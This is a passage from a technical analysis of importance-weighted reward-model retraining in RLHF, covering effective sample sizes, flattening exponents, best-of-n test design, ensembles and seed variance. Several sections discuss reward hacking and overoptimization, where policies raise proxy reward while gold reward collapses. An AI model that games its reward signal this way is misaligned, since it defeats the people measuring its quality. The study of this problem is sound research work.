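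In a large dataset, ESS/n depends only on the two policies. Full importance weights average one over the starting policy's pairs, and their variance is the chi-squared divergence χ² between the two distributions. Therefore

ESS/n ≈ 1 / (1 + χ²).

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, use the same quantity to bound the proxy's error when the shift is not corrected. They define a coverage coefficient C = √(1 + χ²) for single responses. If a proxy's root-mean-square error on its training distribution is e, its average error on the current policy's responses is at most C × e.

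A preference pair contains two responses, so the second moment of its weight is the square of that for a single response. The effective share of pairs is 1/C⁴ if coverage is the same for every prompt, and smaller if coverage varies. With C = 3, the proxy's error can triple under the bound, while full weighting would reduce the effective share to one pair in 81.

Longer responses make this much worse. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such weights across the sciences, shows that 1 + χ² grows exponentially with sequence length if each step's ratio is independent and has the same distribution. If each token contributes a factor of 1.05, 1 + χ² is about 50 for a pair of 40-token summaries and about 31,000 for a pair of 106-token chatbot answers.

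### A calculation at 20 nats

Ackermann and colleagues give no effective sample sizes, so the figures below are a new calculation. Suppose that the log ratio log[ π(y|x) / π₁(y|x) ] is normally distributed over the starting policy's responses, with variance s². The ratio must average one, so the mean of its logarithm is −s²/2. The KL divergence of the current policy from the starting policy is then K = s²/2 nats per response.

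A pair's log-weight is the sum of two such terms. Its variance is 4K and its standard deviation is 2√K. A flattening exponent h multiplies the standard deviation by h, and the effective share becomes

ESS/n = exp(−4h²K).

At K = 20, a moderate value given that the 2025 plots extend to about 80 nats, the log-weight has a standard deviation of 8.9. With full weights, the effective share of pairs is exp(−80), or about 10⁻³⁵. A dataset's effective size can't fall below one pair, so in practice a handful of the 278,496 pairs would dominate the loss. Keeping the effective share at one half would require an exponent of about 0.09 on the weights.

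With h = 0.001, the standard deviation of the log-weight is 0.009, so the weights vary by about 1%. The effective sample size falls by only 22 pairs. Even at K = 80 the weights would vary by less than 2%.

Raising the weights to the power h flattens them, so that they correct for a shift to a policy proportional to π₁^(1−h) π^h. Under the same assumptions, this policy is h²K nats from the starting policy. With K = 20, that is 0.00002 nats for h = 0.001 and 0.018 nats for h = 0.03, so the weights correct for only a tiny part of the shift that the method is meant to address.

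After the weights are rescaled to average one, weighting changes a proxy's average loss by at most the standard deviation of the weights times the standard deviation of the loss across pairs. The same limit applies to the difference in loss between two proxies. With h = 0.001, weighting can reverse the order of two proxies only if their unweighted average losses differ by no more than about 1% of the standard deviation of the pair-by-pair difference.

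In the short-and-long example, unweighted training selects proxy A and full weighting selects proxy B. The selection changes when the exponent on the weights is about 0.24. With an exponent of 0.001, the average loss is still 0.50 for proxy A and 0.60 for proxy B.

### Win rates at different weight strengths

Ackermann and colleagues tested five settings on summaries with Pythia 1B, using two rounds of PPO and one random seed. The table adds the calculated spread and effective share at K = 20 to their results.

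| Exponent h | α | Variation in weights (calculated) | Effective share (calculated) | Gold win rate | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.9% | 99.99% | 74.4% | −6.83 |
| 0.001 | 1.0 | 0.9% | 99.99% | 74.3% | −6.88 |
| 0.003 | 1.0 | 2.7% | 99.93% | 70.0% | −7.36 |
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 9% | 99.2% | 74.3% | −6.87 |
| 0.03 | 1.0 | 27% | 93.1% | 72.2% | −7.12 |
| Ordinary PPO | | | | 64.4% | −7.92 |

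The parameter α is used in a second method of limiting large weights, which replaces w with w / (α + (1 − α)w) before flattening. With α = 0.9, the result can't exceed 10. Ackermann and colleagues used this method in all their main experiments but found it made no noticeable difference. This is probably because so few weights are large. By the log-normal calculation, only about one pair in the whole dataset has a weight above one at K = 20. For almost every other pair, the denominator is very close to 0.9, so the change multiplies nearly all the weights by about the same constant.

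The win rate doesn't rise with the strength of the weights. Ackermann and colleagues describe the exponent as having a noticeable effect, but the lowest win rate, 70.0% at an exponent of 0.003, lies between two settings that both reached 74.3%. The dip is probably due to chance. The five win rates have a standard deviation of 1.9 points, and the two-round method varied by more than that, 2.9 points, across seeds in the main experiment.

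All five settings beat PPO, by 5.6 to 10.0 points. The variation in the weights differs thirtyfold across the settings, so the gain most likely comes from the new proxy and the resets, which all five share. Moving the reference alone gained 7.9 points in the ablation.

The table has no unweighted control, which would be a run with an exponent of 0, but the run at 0.001 is a close substitute. Compared with that run, the weights at 0.01 and 0.03 changed the win rate by 0.0 and −2.1 points. These runs show no sign of a benefit, but one of several points is still possible at those strengths, because the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 4 points if each run has a standard deviation of 2.9.

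The published gains on language models are therefore poor evidence for importance weighting. Ackermann and colleagues used full weights only on the two-dimensional problem, so the language model results aren't evidence against strong weighting either.

They say they chose an exponent of 0.001 because it approximately gives the geometric mean of the token-by-token probability ratios, which they recommend as a guideline. But the chatbot answers have 106 tokens each, so a geometric mean needs an exponent of 1/106, or about 0.009. Over both answers in a pair, it needs 1/212, or about 0.005. An exponent of 0.001 would suit a sequence of 1,000 tokens.

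The guideline may still be reasonable. For a single 40-token summary, it would give an exponent of 0.025, near the top of the tested range. But it also produces nearly uniform weights. With K = 20 and an exponent of 1/106, the weights vary by about 8% and the effective share is still above 99%.

### How nearly equal weights could still matter

The normal approximation may understate the spread of the log-weights. Reinforcement learning often concentrates a policy on a narrow range of outputs, so some of the old responses may contain tokens that the current policy almost never generates. The usual KL estimate misses this because it averages over the current policy's samples. However, for an exponent of 0.001 to produce weights that vary by 27%, the log-weights would need a standard deviation of about 270 nats, thirty times the value calculated above. Anyone running the method can measure this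 standard deviation directly, because the method already computes the log-weights.

A change in the average weight is less likely to matter, because Ackermann and colleagues used AdamW, an optimizer that divides each update by the recent size of the gradients and so largely cancels a constant factor. Flattened weights average below one because most old pairs have become less likely. The calculated average is 0.96 for an exponent of 0.001 and 0.31 for 0.03. With plain gradient descent, an average of 0.31 would act like cutting the learning rate by about two thirds.

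The win rates count against a more serious possibility, that a 1% tilt matters because the training loss is almost flat in some directions. Many proxies could then fit the old pairs about equally well but rank the current policy's outputs differently, and the tilt might be enough to determine which one training produces. But for small exponents, the tilt grows in proportion to the exponent. If an exponent of 0.001 gave a useful push, 0.03 should have pushed about thirty times as hard, and the win rates show no sign of that.

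Small changes in the weights can also alter the proxy's errors as a new seed would, but arbitrary weights of the same size would have the same effect. Shuffling the weights among the pairs would test for this effect, because shuffling keeps the weights' distribution and removes their connection to the policy.

Three extra arms would answer most of these questions: one with an exponent of 0, one with shuffled weights, and one with an exponent near 0.1, which would leave an effective share of about 45% at K = 20. If all three start from the same saved policy, each needs one retraining and one round of PPO, which would take less than four hours on the hardware used in 2025.

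### Whether deep networks respond to weights

Stronger weights might also have little effect on a large network. The main test in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2019) trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 small images. The weights favoured one class over the other by ratios of up to 256 to 1. Early in training, the network assigned more images to the favoured class, but after 1,000 passes over the data, the weights had no clear effect on how many images it put in each class.

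Byrd and Lipton also compared the predictions image by image. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on a test image's label. Models trained with the same weighting but different random seeds agreed 78% of the time, so by the end of training, changing the weighting affected predictions no more than changing the seed. The effect of weighting also faded when they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge whether two sentences meant the same thing.

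The explanation lies in the logistic loss. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by making all its scores larger. Consider an example with weight w that the network classifies correctly by a margin z. Its loss is approximately

w e^(−z) = e^(−(z − log w)),

so the weight has the same effect as shifting the margin by log w. As margins grow without limit, a fixed shift becomes negligible. For linear classifiers on separable data, theorists have proved that the decision boundary converges to the one with the largest margin, whatever the weights.

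Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, traced the problem to this exponential tail. They replaced it with one that falls as 1/z^α for large margins z, where α now sets how fast the loss falls. A weight w then rescales the margin by a factor of w^(1/α) and keeps its influence however large the margins become. In experiments with neural networks on images, test accuracy was up to 9% higher with the new weighted loss than with the usual weighted loss.

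Wang and colleagues' theory supports using weights stronger than the standard ones. They considered a linear classifier trained on τ times as many positive examples as negative ones and tested on equal numbers. Ordinary importance weighting would give each negative example a weight of τ. They proved that a weight near τ³ leads to a small error when there is enough data, while the largest-margin classifier has an error of at least one eighth. That weight corresponds to a flattening exponent of 3 instead of 0.001. But there are only two possible weights in this setting, so no single example can dominate the loss as a preference pair can.

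The Bradley-Terry loss is also a logistic loss, so these results are directly relevant to reward models. If a proxy is flexible enough to rank every gold-labelled pair correctly, weighted and unweighted training should produce increasingly similar proxies over many passes.

The 2025 proxies trained for a single pass, about 4,350 steps, so they probably stopped in the early stage where Byrd and Lipton found that weights still matter. A replication that trains its proxy for several passes might find a smaller effect of weighting just because it trained longer. Byrd and Lipton also found that L2 regularization, a penalty on large parameters, restored some of the effect in longer training, while dropout did not.

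Even early in training, the weights have a noticeable effect only if they differ enough between pairs. With K = 20 and an exponent of 0.001, a pair two standard deviations above the average log-weight counts only 3.6% more than a pair two standard deviations below it. With an exponent of 0.03, it counts about three times as much, still far below the ratios of up to 256 to 1 that Byrd and Lipton used.

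### Weights and the features a network learns

Weights could also influence which features a network learns. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a simplified setting called a single-index model. Each input x is a list of d random Gaussian numbers, and the true reward depends on x only through its component u along one hidden direction. A two-layer network first has to find that direction, then learn how the reward varies along it.

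Each training example has weight exp(y/β₁), where y is its noisy reward label and β₁ is a temperature. These weights are closely related to importance weights, since the probability ratio between the optimal policy under a KL penalty and the reference policy is proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the penalty coefficient.

Take the reward −(u⁴ − 6u² + 3). Near a random starting point, an unweighted network can detect the hidden direction only through a fourth-order pattern, which takes on the order of d³ examples. Weighting changes the training signal from y to

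y e^(y/β₁) = y + y²/β₁ + …,

and the y² term contains a second-order pattern. The network then needs only on the order of d examples, apart from logarithmic factors.

In this example the useful signal shrinks as 1/β₁, and the number of examples needed grows as β₁². Flattening the weights with exponent h is the same as dividing the temperature β₁ by h, so an exponent of 0.001 would make the signal a thousand times weaker and require a million times as many examples. The theory of Higuchi and colleagues favours moderate weights. They note that a very high temperature makes the weighting nearly uniform and removes its benefit. They also need β₁ to stay above a fixed threshold, because very uneven weights would make the network concentrate on a few misleading examples.

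It is hard to say how much of this applies to language models. The network in the theory starts from random parameters and learns from reward scores, whereas a proxy learns from comparisons and starts from a fine-tuned language model, which may already have the features it needs. Higuchi and colleagues also analyse weights computed from an imperfect proxy, and find that the proxy's mistakes amplify the errors of the new fit. These weights resemble those of a policy trained against an imperfect proxy.

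### A weighted and unweighted comparison in advertising

Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026) made the comparison missing from the 2025 study, but in advertising. In *Beyond IPS*, they trained reward models to predict ad clicks, using logs from one ad-ranking policy, to estimate how well several candidate policies would do. The weighted and unweighted reward models had the same architecture, data and optimizer, and differed only in the weights on the training examples.

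In Malmir and colleagues' simulator, users and ads each have three features, and a known function gives the true click probability. The reward model is a network with one hidden layer of 64 units, trained for 30 passes over 20,000 logged examples. They estimated the weights with a classifier that learned which policy had chosen an ad. One version of the weights shifted the logs towards a single candidate policy, and another shifted them towards an equal mixture of all the candidates.

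The table shows the average error in a policy's predicted click rate, as a percentage of the true rate, over 350 trials. Overlap is the effective share of examples under the true weights.

| Overlap | Unweighted | Weighted towards one policy | Weighted towards the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | 7.20% | 3.61% | 2.65% |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 2.58% | 2.80% | 1.94% |
| 0.7 or more | 1.59% | 2.32% | 1.86% |

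Off-policy correction in RLHF most resembles the single-target version, which halved the error when overlap was low and slightly increased it otherwise. The mixture did better throughout, probably because its weights are more even. At low overlap, the unweighted model identified the best candidate in 67% of trials, compared with 75% for the single target and 81% for the mixture.

Malmir and colleagues also varied the strength of the weights by capping them. With a cap of 1, which only allows weights to be reduced, the error at an overlap of 0.3 to 0.4 was 6.2% to 6.6%, close to the unweighted model's 6.7% to 7.3%. Caps of 10 or more reduced the error by 4 to 8 percentage points at overlaps of 0.2 to 0.4. Stronger weights made a clear difference where the shift was large, a pattern that does not appear in the language-model results.

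The benefit was smaller on real traffic. Weighting towards the mixture reduced the average error from 14.1% to 11.6% and raised the rate of picking the best of five candidates from 36% to 40%. The four-point increase is weak evidence of better selection, because the two leading candidates were so close that their estimated order reversed in 24 of 50 random subsamples.

The simulator favors weighting much more than text does, for three reasons. A network with 64 hidden units probably can't reproduce a reward surface built from 400 overlapping bumps, so it is misspecified. Its training labels are click probabilities instead of yes-or-no outcomes, which gives the loss a finite minimum and keeps the effect of the weights from fading as it did for Byrd and Lipton. The shift is also small. Under the log-normal assumption, the simulator's lowest target overlap of 0.25 corresponds to a KL divergence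 of only 0.7 nats for a single example, compared with tens of nats for a language model after PPO.

The effective sample size can also mislead. When Malmir and colleagues hid the ad features from the classifier that estimates the weights, it could no longer tell the policies apart and gave every example the same weight. The estimated effective sample size, as a share of all examples, rose from 0.59 to 1.00, although the policies differed as much as before.

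Flattening the weights has the same effect. An effective share of 99.99% at an exponent of 0.001 means that the weights barely change the training loss. It does not show that the old pairs cover the current policy's outputs. A study of reweighted reward models should therefore report two effective sample sizes, one computed with the full weights to measure the overlap and one with the training weights to measure the strength of the correction.

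## Testing with best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. It tests more directly whether reweighting improves a proxy. All the responses come from the unchanged starting policy, so there is no value network or KL reference, and nothing to reset. If two proxies choose from the same responses, any difference in gold reward comes from the reward models. The distribution shift is also small enough to use the importance weights at full strength.

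Ackermann and colleagues report no best-of-n results in their 2025 study. As of December 2026, no one else seems to have published a comparison of reweighted and unweighted proxies under best-of-n.

### What best-of-n isolates

Best-of-n depends only on how the proxy ranks the responses to a prompt, so the scale and variance of its scores don't affect which response it selects, though both matter in PPO. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) uses best-of-n for this reason, to separate the quality of a reward model from the workings of PPO.

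Razin and colleagues proved that a reward model that ranks every response correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, but not always for RLHF. Choosing the response with the highest gold score therefore gives the highest gold reward that any proxy could reach with the same responses. This upper bound requires no extra scoring, since the test needs those gold scores anyway. It is a stricter standard than the gold reward reached by a proxy trained on fresh labels, which would still make some errors.

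### The closest published comparison

In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) compared weighted and unweighted reward models, but they learned the weights instead of computing them from probability ratios. They started with 155,577 human preference pairs from Arena, a site where people compare chatbot answers, and a target set of 6,796 labelled pairs on science, mathematics and coding. They differentiated through the training run to find weights for the Arena pairs that lowered the trained model's loss on the target set.

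Weighting reduced the loss of a half-billion-parameter reward model on held-out target pairs from 0.663 to 0.557. Scoring every response equally would give 0.693, so the unweighted model had learned little that was useful for the target. A separate experiment used the small model to learn weights for a mixture of 45,000 Arena pairs and 5,000 science, mathematics and coding pairs. Those weights also improved models of up to 7 billion parameters, each trained for one pass over the weighted data.

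This is only indirect support for off-policy correction. The method needs labelled pairs from the target distribution, a requirement that importance weighting is meant to avoid. Learned weights can also reduce the influence of careless or hostile labellers, but gold labels don't have that problem. Driss and colleagues judged their models by held-out loss and by how well the scores ranked chatbots, so they did not test best-of-n either.

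### The size of the weights

Let F be a response's rank under the proxy, meaning the share of the starting policy's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. A response with rank F wins if the other n − 1 responses all score lower, which has probability F^(n−1). Any of the n draws could be the winner, so the probability of the response under best-of-n, divided by its probability under the starting policy, is

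w = n F^(n−1).

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves this formula in a general setting. Since F is at most 1, a single response's weight never exceeds n, and a pair's weight never exceeds n². The KL divergence is the average of log w over the selected responses. The average of log F over them is −1/n, which gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

or 1.84 nats at n = 16.

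*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling, log n − (n − 1)/n, is an upper bound, because it ignores duplicate responses. If a policy can give only two answers, each half the time, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n becomes. The formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. At n = 16 that is 480δ, which is negligible for summaries sampled at temperature 1.0 unless one of them is unusually likely.

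*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives the corresponding bound on the chi-squared divergence, (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). The effective share of single responses is therefore (2n − 1)/n², and squaring it gives the share of pairs. The last column shows that share of the 278,496 pairs in the 2025 study.

| n | KL (nats) | Largest pair weight | Effective share of responses | Effective share of pairs | Effective number of pairs |
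|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 16 | 44% | 19% | 53,300 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 256 | 12% | 1.5% | 4,100 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 4,096 | 3.1% | 0.10% | 270 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 65,536 | 0.8% | 0.006% | 17 |

Full weights are usable up to about n = 16, but after reinforcement learning to 20 nats they would make the loss depend almost entirely on a handful of pairs. The upper limit on the weights also helps, since log-normal weights at 1.84 nats would leave only about 180 effective pairs instead of 4,100. The error bound from the 2025 study is still uninformative at n = 16 because it depends on the largest weight, 256, not the typical one.

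Flattening the weights by raising them to the power h has the same effect, apart from a constant factor, as replacing n with 1 + h(n − 1). At n = 16, an exponent of 0.5 gives the weights for best-of-8.5 and about 13,700 effective pairs. The exponent of 0.001 that Ackermann and colleagues used would give the weights for best-of-1.015, which is almost no selection.

Best-of-n involves a different kind of shift from reinforcement learning. The proxy scores only responses from the starting policy, as in its training pairs, but some of them matter more than they did in training. Much of unweighted training goes into ordering middling responses, while best-of-16 depends mostly on ordering the best few. One could weight each pair by how likely its two responses are to be the top two of 16. That weight is ½n(n − 1)G^(n−2), where G is the rank of the lower response, and it leaves about 8,400 effective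 pairs.

### The target depends on the proxy

The weights depend on the proxy they are meant to correct. F is a response's rank under the unweighted proxy, so the reweighted proxy is trained for the responses that the unweighted proxy would select. Selecting from the whole pool with the reweighted proxy then gives a different distribution of responses.

At n = 16, responses in the old proxy's top fifth carry 97% of the weight, while a response at the median has a weight of about 0.0005. The reweighted proxy may therefore learn little about mid-ranked responses and overrate some of them, and best-of-n would then select those. The problem is milder with PPO because the policy continues from where training against the old proxy ended, so the new proxy at first scores outputs much like those that the weights emphasize.

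*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that if no Bradley-Terry model reproduces the labellers' preferences exactly, the best-fitting reward model depends on which responses it trains on. With human labels, the best proxy can therefore depend on the target distribution, which itself depends on the proxy. One can recompute the ranks and retrain until the choices stop changing, but this process is not guaranteed to converge.

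One simpler remedy is to average each pair's weight with 1, which keeps some training on ordinary pairs and raises the effective number of pairs at n = 16 to about 15,600. Another is to have the old proxy shortlist the quarter of responses it scores highest, then have the reweighted proxy choose among those. This changes the selection procedure, so for a fair comparison the unweighted proxies would have to choose from the same shortlist.

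### Running the test

1. Train an unweighted proxy on gold-labelled pairs from the starting policy.
2. Estimate F for both responses in each pair by comparing their proxy scores with those of new responses to the same prompt.
3. Train new proxies from several seeds in each of three arms: equal weights, full weights for n = 16, and the same weights shuffled among the pairs.
4. Draw a common pool of, say, 256 responses to each of 2,000 held-out prompts, at the temperature used for the training pairs. Score the pool with the gold model and every proxy.
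5. Plot each proxy's average gold score against n, from 1 to 64.

Step 2 needs no new labels, but it takes the most compute. Fifteen new responses per pair add up to about 4.2 million responses. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports using about 700 A100 hours to generate 12.5 million responses with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and score them. At that rate, step 2 would take about 230 A100 hours and the pool in step 4 about 30. Fifteen responses give only a rough rank, so fitting a smooth curve to each prompt's scores would help.

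For step 5, Coste and colleagues describe an unbiased estimator that reuses the same N responses for every n. Sort them from the lowest proxy score to the highest, and let gᵢ be the gold score of the response in position i. Then

average gold score at n = Σ gᵢ × C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n), summed from i = n to N,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all groups of n in which response i has the highest proxy score. For example, suppose that four responses, in order of proxy score, have gold scores of 0, 2, 3 and 1. The estimates for n = 1 to 4 are 1.5, 1.83, 1.5 and 1, so gold reward rises and then falls as selection gets stronger.

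Each arm of the test needs proxies trained with several seeds. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models of each size on the same preference data, from five pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning seeds. On summaries, the accuracy of the smallest models varied by only 0.3 points around 65.8%, yet two models with different pretraining seeds chose a different best-of-16 response more than half the time. Proxies that start from the same pretrained model should agree more often, but with only one proxy per arm, a difference between arms could still come from the seed rather than the correction weights.

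It also helps to express the result relative to the benefit of using a reward model at all. In a best-of-8 comparison with 1,000 prompts and 50 runs, *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) divides the gain over a baseline by the baseline's own gain over choosing a response at random. Unlike a percentage change in gold score, this ratio doesn't depend on the gold model's zero point.

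### Reading the result

At n = 1 there is only one sample, so all the curves must start at the same point. At n = 2 the choice is between an ordinary pair of samples, and the unweighted proxies should do at least as well as the reweighted ones. The results would support the correction if the reweighted proxies then overtook the unweighted ones by about n = 16, consistently across seeds, and the proxies with shuffled weights did not.

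The test would count against the correction at this strength if the reweighted and unweighted curves differed by no more than the variation between seeds. It would also count against the correction if shuffled weights produced an equal gain, since that gain could not come from matching the policy. The test can be informative even if the curves do not turn downwards. Coste and colleagues found overoptimization hard to observe under best-of-n even at n = 12,500, and mislabelled a quarter of their pairs to make it visible.

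If the reweighted proxies did worse, the result would be harder to interpret, because full weights reduce the effective data from 278,496 pairs to about 4,100. An extra arm could use unweighted proxies trained on 4,100 pairs chosen at random. If the reweighted proxies beat those but lost to the unweighted proxies trained on all the pairs, the weights would be helping, but not enough to make up for the loss of effective data. An exponent of 0.5 might then work better.

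Neither outcome would show what happens after long reinforcement learning, because a shift of 1.84 nats is small and a proxy that performs well there may still fail at 20 nats. A clear benefit would show that weighting can improve a language-model proxy, but it would not explain the 2025 gains, which came with nearly equal weights.

### Reward model ensembles under best-of-n

Results for ensembles, an older remedy, give some idea of how much a better proxy can help under best-of-n. Coste and colleagues trained five 44-million-parameter proxies on the same pairs with different seeds, and used a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They combined the five scores by taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average.

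At n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats, the ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single proxy, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With the wrong labels, averaging the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimization, but the two more cautious rules for combining them did not.

Those percentages depend on the zero point of the gold score, so win rates are easier to interpret. The table shows how often the response chosen with the disagreement penalty had a higher gold score than the response chosen with a single proxy. A win rate of 50% would mean no difference.

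| Proxy size | Wrong labels | Win rate against single proxies |
|---|---|---|
| 44 million | none | 57.2% |
| 44 million | 25% | 58.2% |
| 7 million | 25% | 61.3% |
| 1.3 billion | 25% | 73.8% |

Eisenstein and colleagues later found, using human labels, that ensembles beat single reward models, especially when their members had different pretraining seeds. But the ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because all the members sometimes made the same mistake, such as rewarding a wordy answer that missed the question. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows formally that as an ensemble grows, the policy it produces approaches the one that is optimal for the members' average reward, so any bias they share remains.

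Importance weighting targets a bias that all the proxies share because they are fitted to the wrong mix of responses. It could therefore complement averaging over seeds. The proposed test can check this without training more proxies, by putting their scores on a common scale, averaging them over the seeds in each arm, and repeating the best-of-n selection. If the reweighted average then selected responses with higher gold reward than the unweighted average did, the difference would be hard to attribute to lucky seeds.

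## Checking whether the result survives a change of setup

Until someone runs the best-of-n test, the evidence for off-policy correction comes from training runs that mostly share one setup, with short responses, small models, labels from a single gold model and, in most cases, one random seed. Ackermann and colleagues varied some of these choices in 2025, and correction generally still outperformed PPO. But a 2026 study from the same group shows that the size of the improvement depends heavily on how well the uncorrected baseline performs.

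### How much seeds and baselines vary

All the 2025 sweeps and ablations by Ackermann and colleagues use one seed. The seed alone can determine whether PPO overoptimizes, as it did in two of the four 1B runs by Huang and colleagues.

The single-seed PPO baseline for this model and task has a win rate of 59.6% in the ablation, 59.7% in the longer run and 64.4% in the test of flattening exponents. The first two are probably the same run, since the corrected win rates beside them are identical. The third comes from the deduplicated version of Pythia 1B, which was pretrained on text with repeated documents removed. The difference of almost five points may come from the model, the seed or both.

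The gain from correction varies much less than the baseline. With two rounds of PPO, correction adds 9.0 points in the ablation, 10.0 in the flattening test at the default setting, and 8.5 on average over the three seeds. Runs in the same table probably share a starting policy and preference pairs, so chance differences at those stages affect both arms. Comparing the corrected 74.4% from one table with the uncorrected 59.6% from another would give a gain of 14.8 points.

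In the 2026 follow-up, Ackermann and colleagues ran three chatbot pipelines for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which give a rough idea of how much noise is removed by comparing runs within the same pipeline. Win rates varied by 20 points overall, but resets changed the win rate within each pipeline by only −2.8, −0.5 and 3.9 points. The standard deviation of these differences is 3.4 points, compared with 12.7 for unrelated runs with the same spread.

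After accounting for the reference reset, the gain in the 2025 ablation is 4.2 points. With a standard deviation of 3.4, about eight paired seeds would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size. This estimate is rough because three pipelines are too few to estimate the standard deviation precisely.

Baselines differ far more between studies. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used the same gold model for the policies in this table, which gives win rates without correction:

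| Task and model | PPO, 2025 | GRPO, 2026 follow-up | GRPO, Ono and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9 ± 2.7% | 62.2% | 21.0 ± 5.4% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 82.5% | 66.9 ± 3.1% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | different judge | 26.9 ± 5.1% |

A weak KL penalty is the most likely reason for the low figures in the last column. For Pythia 1B, Ono and colleagues report results for β between 0.001 and 0.01, while the values considered in the 2026 follow-up were between 0.03 and 0.08. At β = 0.01, gold reward peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 nats and then fell while proxy reward kept rising. The proxy's accuracy on policy samples dropped towards 50%, the level expected from random guessing. The main 2025 runs stopped well short of such a collapse.

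In this setup, off-policy correction raised Pythia 1B's win rate from 21.0% to 57.6% on one seed. The 36.6-point gain is nearly seven times the baseline's standard deviation, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. This result is the best evidence so far that the whole procedure can prevent much of a collapse in gold reward.

This result is weaker evidence for the weights, since a new proxy trained without them might have helped as much. The corrected policy also finished below the 62.2% that ordinary GRPO with a tuned penalty reached in the follow-up. Ono and colleagues' own method reached 60.0 ± 2.0% without retraining the proxy. It shrinks or reverses policy updates whose direction would flip if the proxy changed slightly.

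Overoptimized runs also seem to vary more. Across six combinations of task and model, the uncorrected GRPO runs had a typical standard deviation of 4.6 points, compared with 2.6 for Ono and colleagues' method. The standard deviation of 2.7 points measured for PPO on Pythia 1B may therefore understate the noise in a baseline that has begun to collapse.

### The number of preference pairs

Ackermann and colleagues repeated the 2025 comparison with Pythia 1B on summaries, using datasets of 25,000 to 200,000 pairs. The corrected policy's win rate fell gradually as the dataset shrank, but the policy still beat PPO. DPO and Weighted Preference Optimization beat both when pairs were scarce and fell behind as the dataset grew. A team with few labels would therefore do better to start with one of those two methods.

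The main summarization comparison favoured the DPO-style baselines in one respect. Ackermann and colleagues stopped training them after 100,000 samples because longer training made them worse, possibly by overfitting to the training prompts.

This sweep hardly tests whether importance weighting does worse on small datasets, as it should in theory because uneven weights reduce the effective number of pairs. With the study's flattening exponent of 0.001 and a policy 20 nats from its starting point, weighting reduces the effective size of a 25,000-pair dataset by only about two pairs. An exponent of 0.1 would leave about 11,200 effective pairs and show whether the correction's benefit outweighs that loss.

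No one has published results for off-policy correction with more than 278,496 pairs. Ono and colleagues tested their own method with 116,000 to 2.3 million pairs. Its lead over GRPO was largest with the least data and shrank as the proxy improved. Beyond a million pairs, the proxy overfitted and both methods got worse. Off-policy correction might follow the same pattern, since a more accurate proxy leaves less to correct.

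### The interval between retrainings

Ackermann and colleagues retrained the proxy every 10,000, 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 samples. Longer intervals gave a higher final gold score and more gold reward at the same KL divergence, even though frequent retraining would keep the weights up to date. Shorter intervals did better only early in training, which could matter to someone limited to a short run.

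They suspect the value network, which is inaccurate for about 20,000 samples after each reset. The table shows what that figure implies for a run of 300,000 samples, with running time estimated from the reported 52 minutes per retraining.

| Samples between retrainings | Retrainings | Running time (calculated) | Samples with an inaccurate value network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 | 34 hours | 100% |
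| 25,000 | 11 | 19 hours | 80% |
| 50,000 | 5 | 13 hours | 40% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 11 hours | 20% |

The value network doesn't have time to converge in 10,000 samples, but that can't fully explain the pattern, because a similar one appears under GRPO with reference resets, and GRPO has no value network.

The weights probably had little effect on the result. At an exponent of 0.001 they are almost equal no matter how recently they were computed, so the sweep mainly compares how often the reference, value network and proxy change. To test whether fresh weights help, one could retrain the proxy every 25,000 samples with a larger exponent, but move the reference and reset the value network only every 100,000. Intervals longer than 100,000 samples might do better still, because the longest interval in the sweep was also the best.

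### A different labeller and judge

To check whether the gain depended on the Skywork gold model, Ackermann and colleagues replaced it with GPT-4.1 nano, which labelled the training pairs for Pythia 1B and judged the final summaries against the references.

| | Starting policy | PPO | Corrected, m = 2 | Corrected, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate judged by GPT-4.1 nano | 30.1% | 57.0% | 62.9% | 70.4% |

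The gain over PPO is 13.4 points after three rounds, compared with 10.7 for the Skywork model. The two gains are indistinguishable because there is only a single run here, but the result doesn't depend on one gold model.

GPT-4.1 nano slightly favoured whichever summary came first, so for the final evaluation Ackermann and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and counted inconsistent answers as ties. If a tenth of the comparisons were ties, counting each as half a win instead of none would raise the win rate by five percentage points. The gain between the two policies would change only if they tied at different rates, so a replication should report the share of ties for each.

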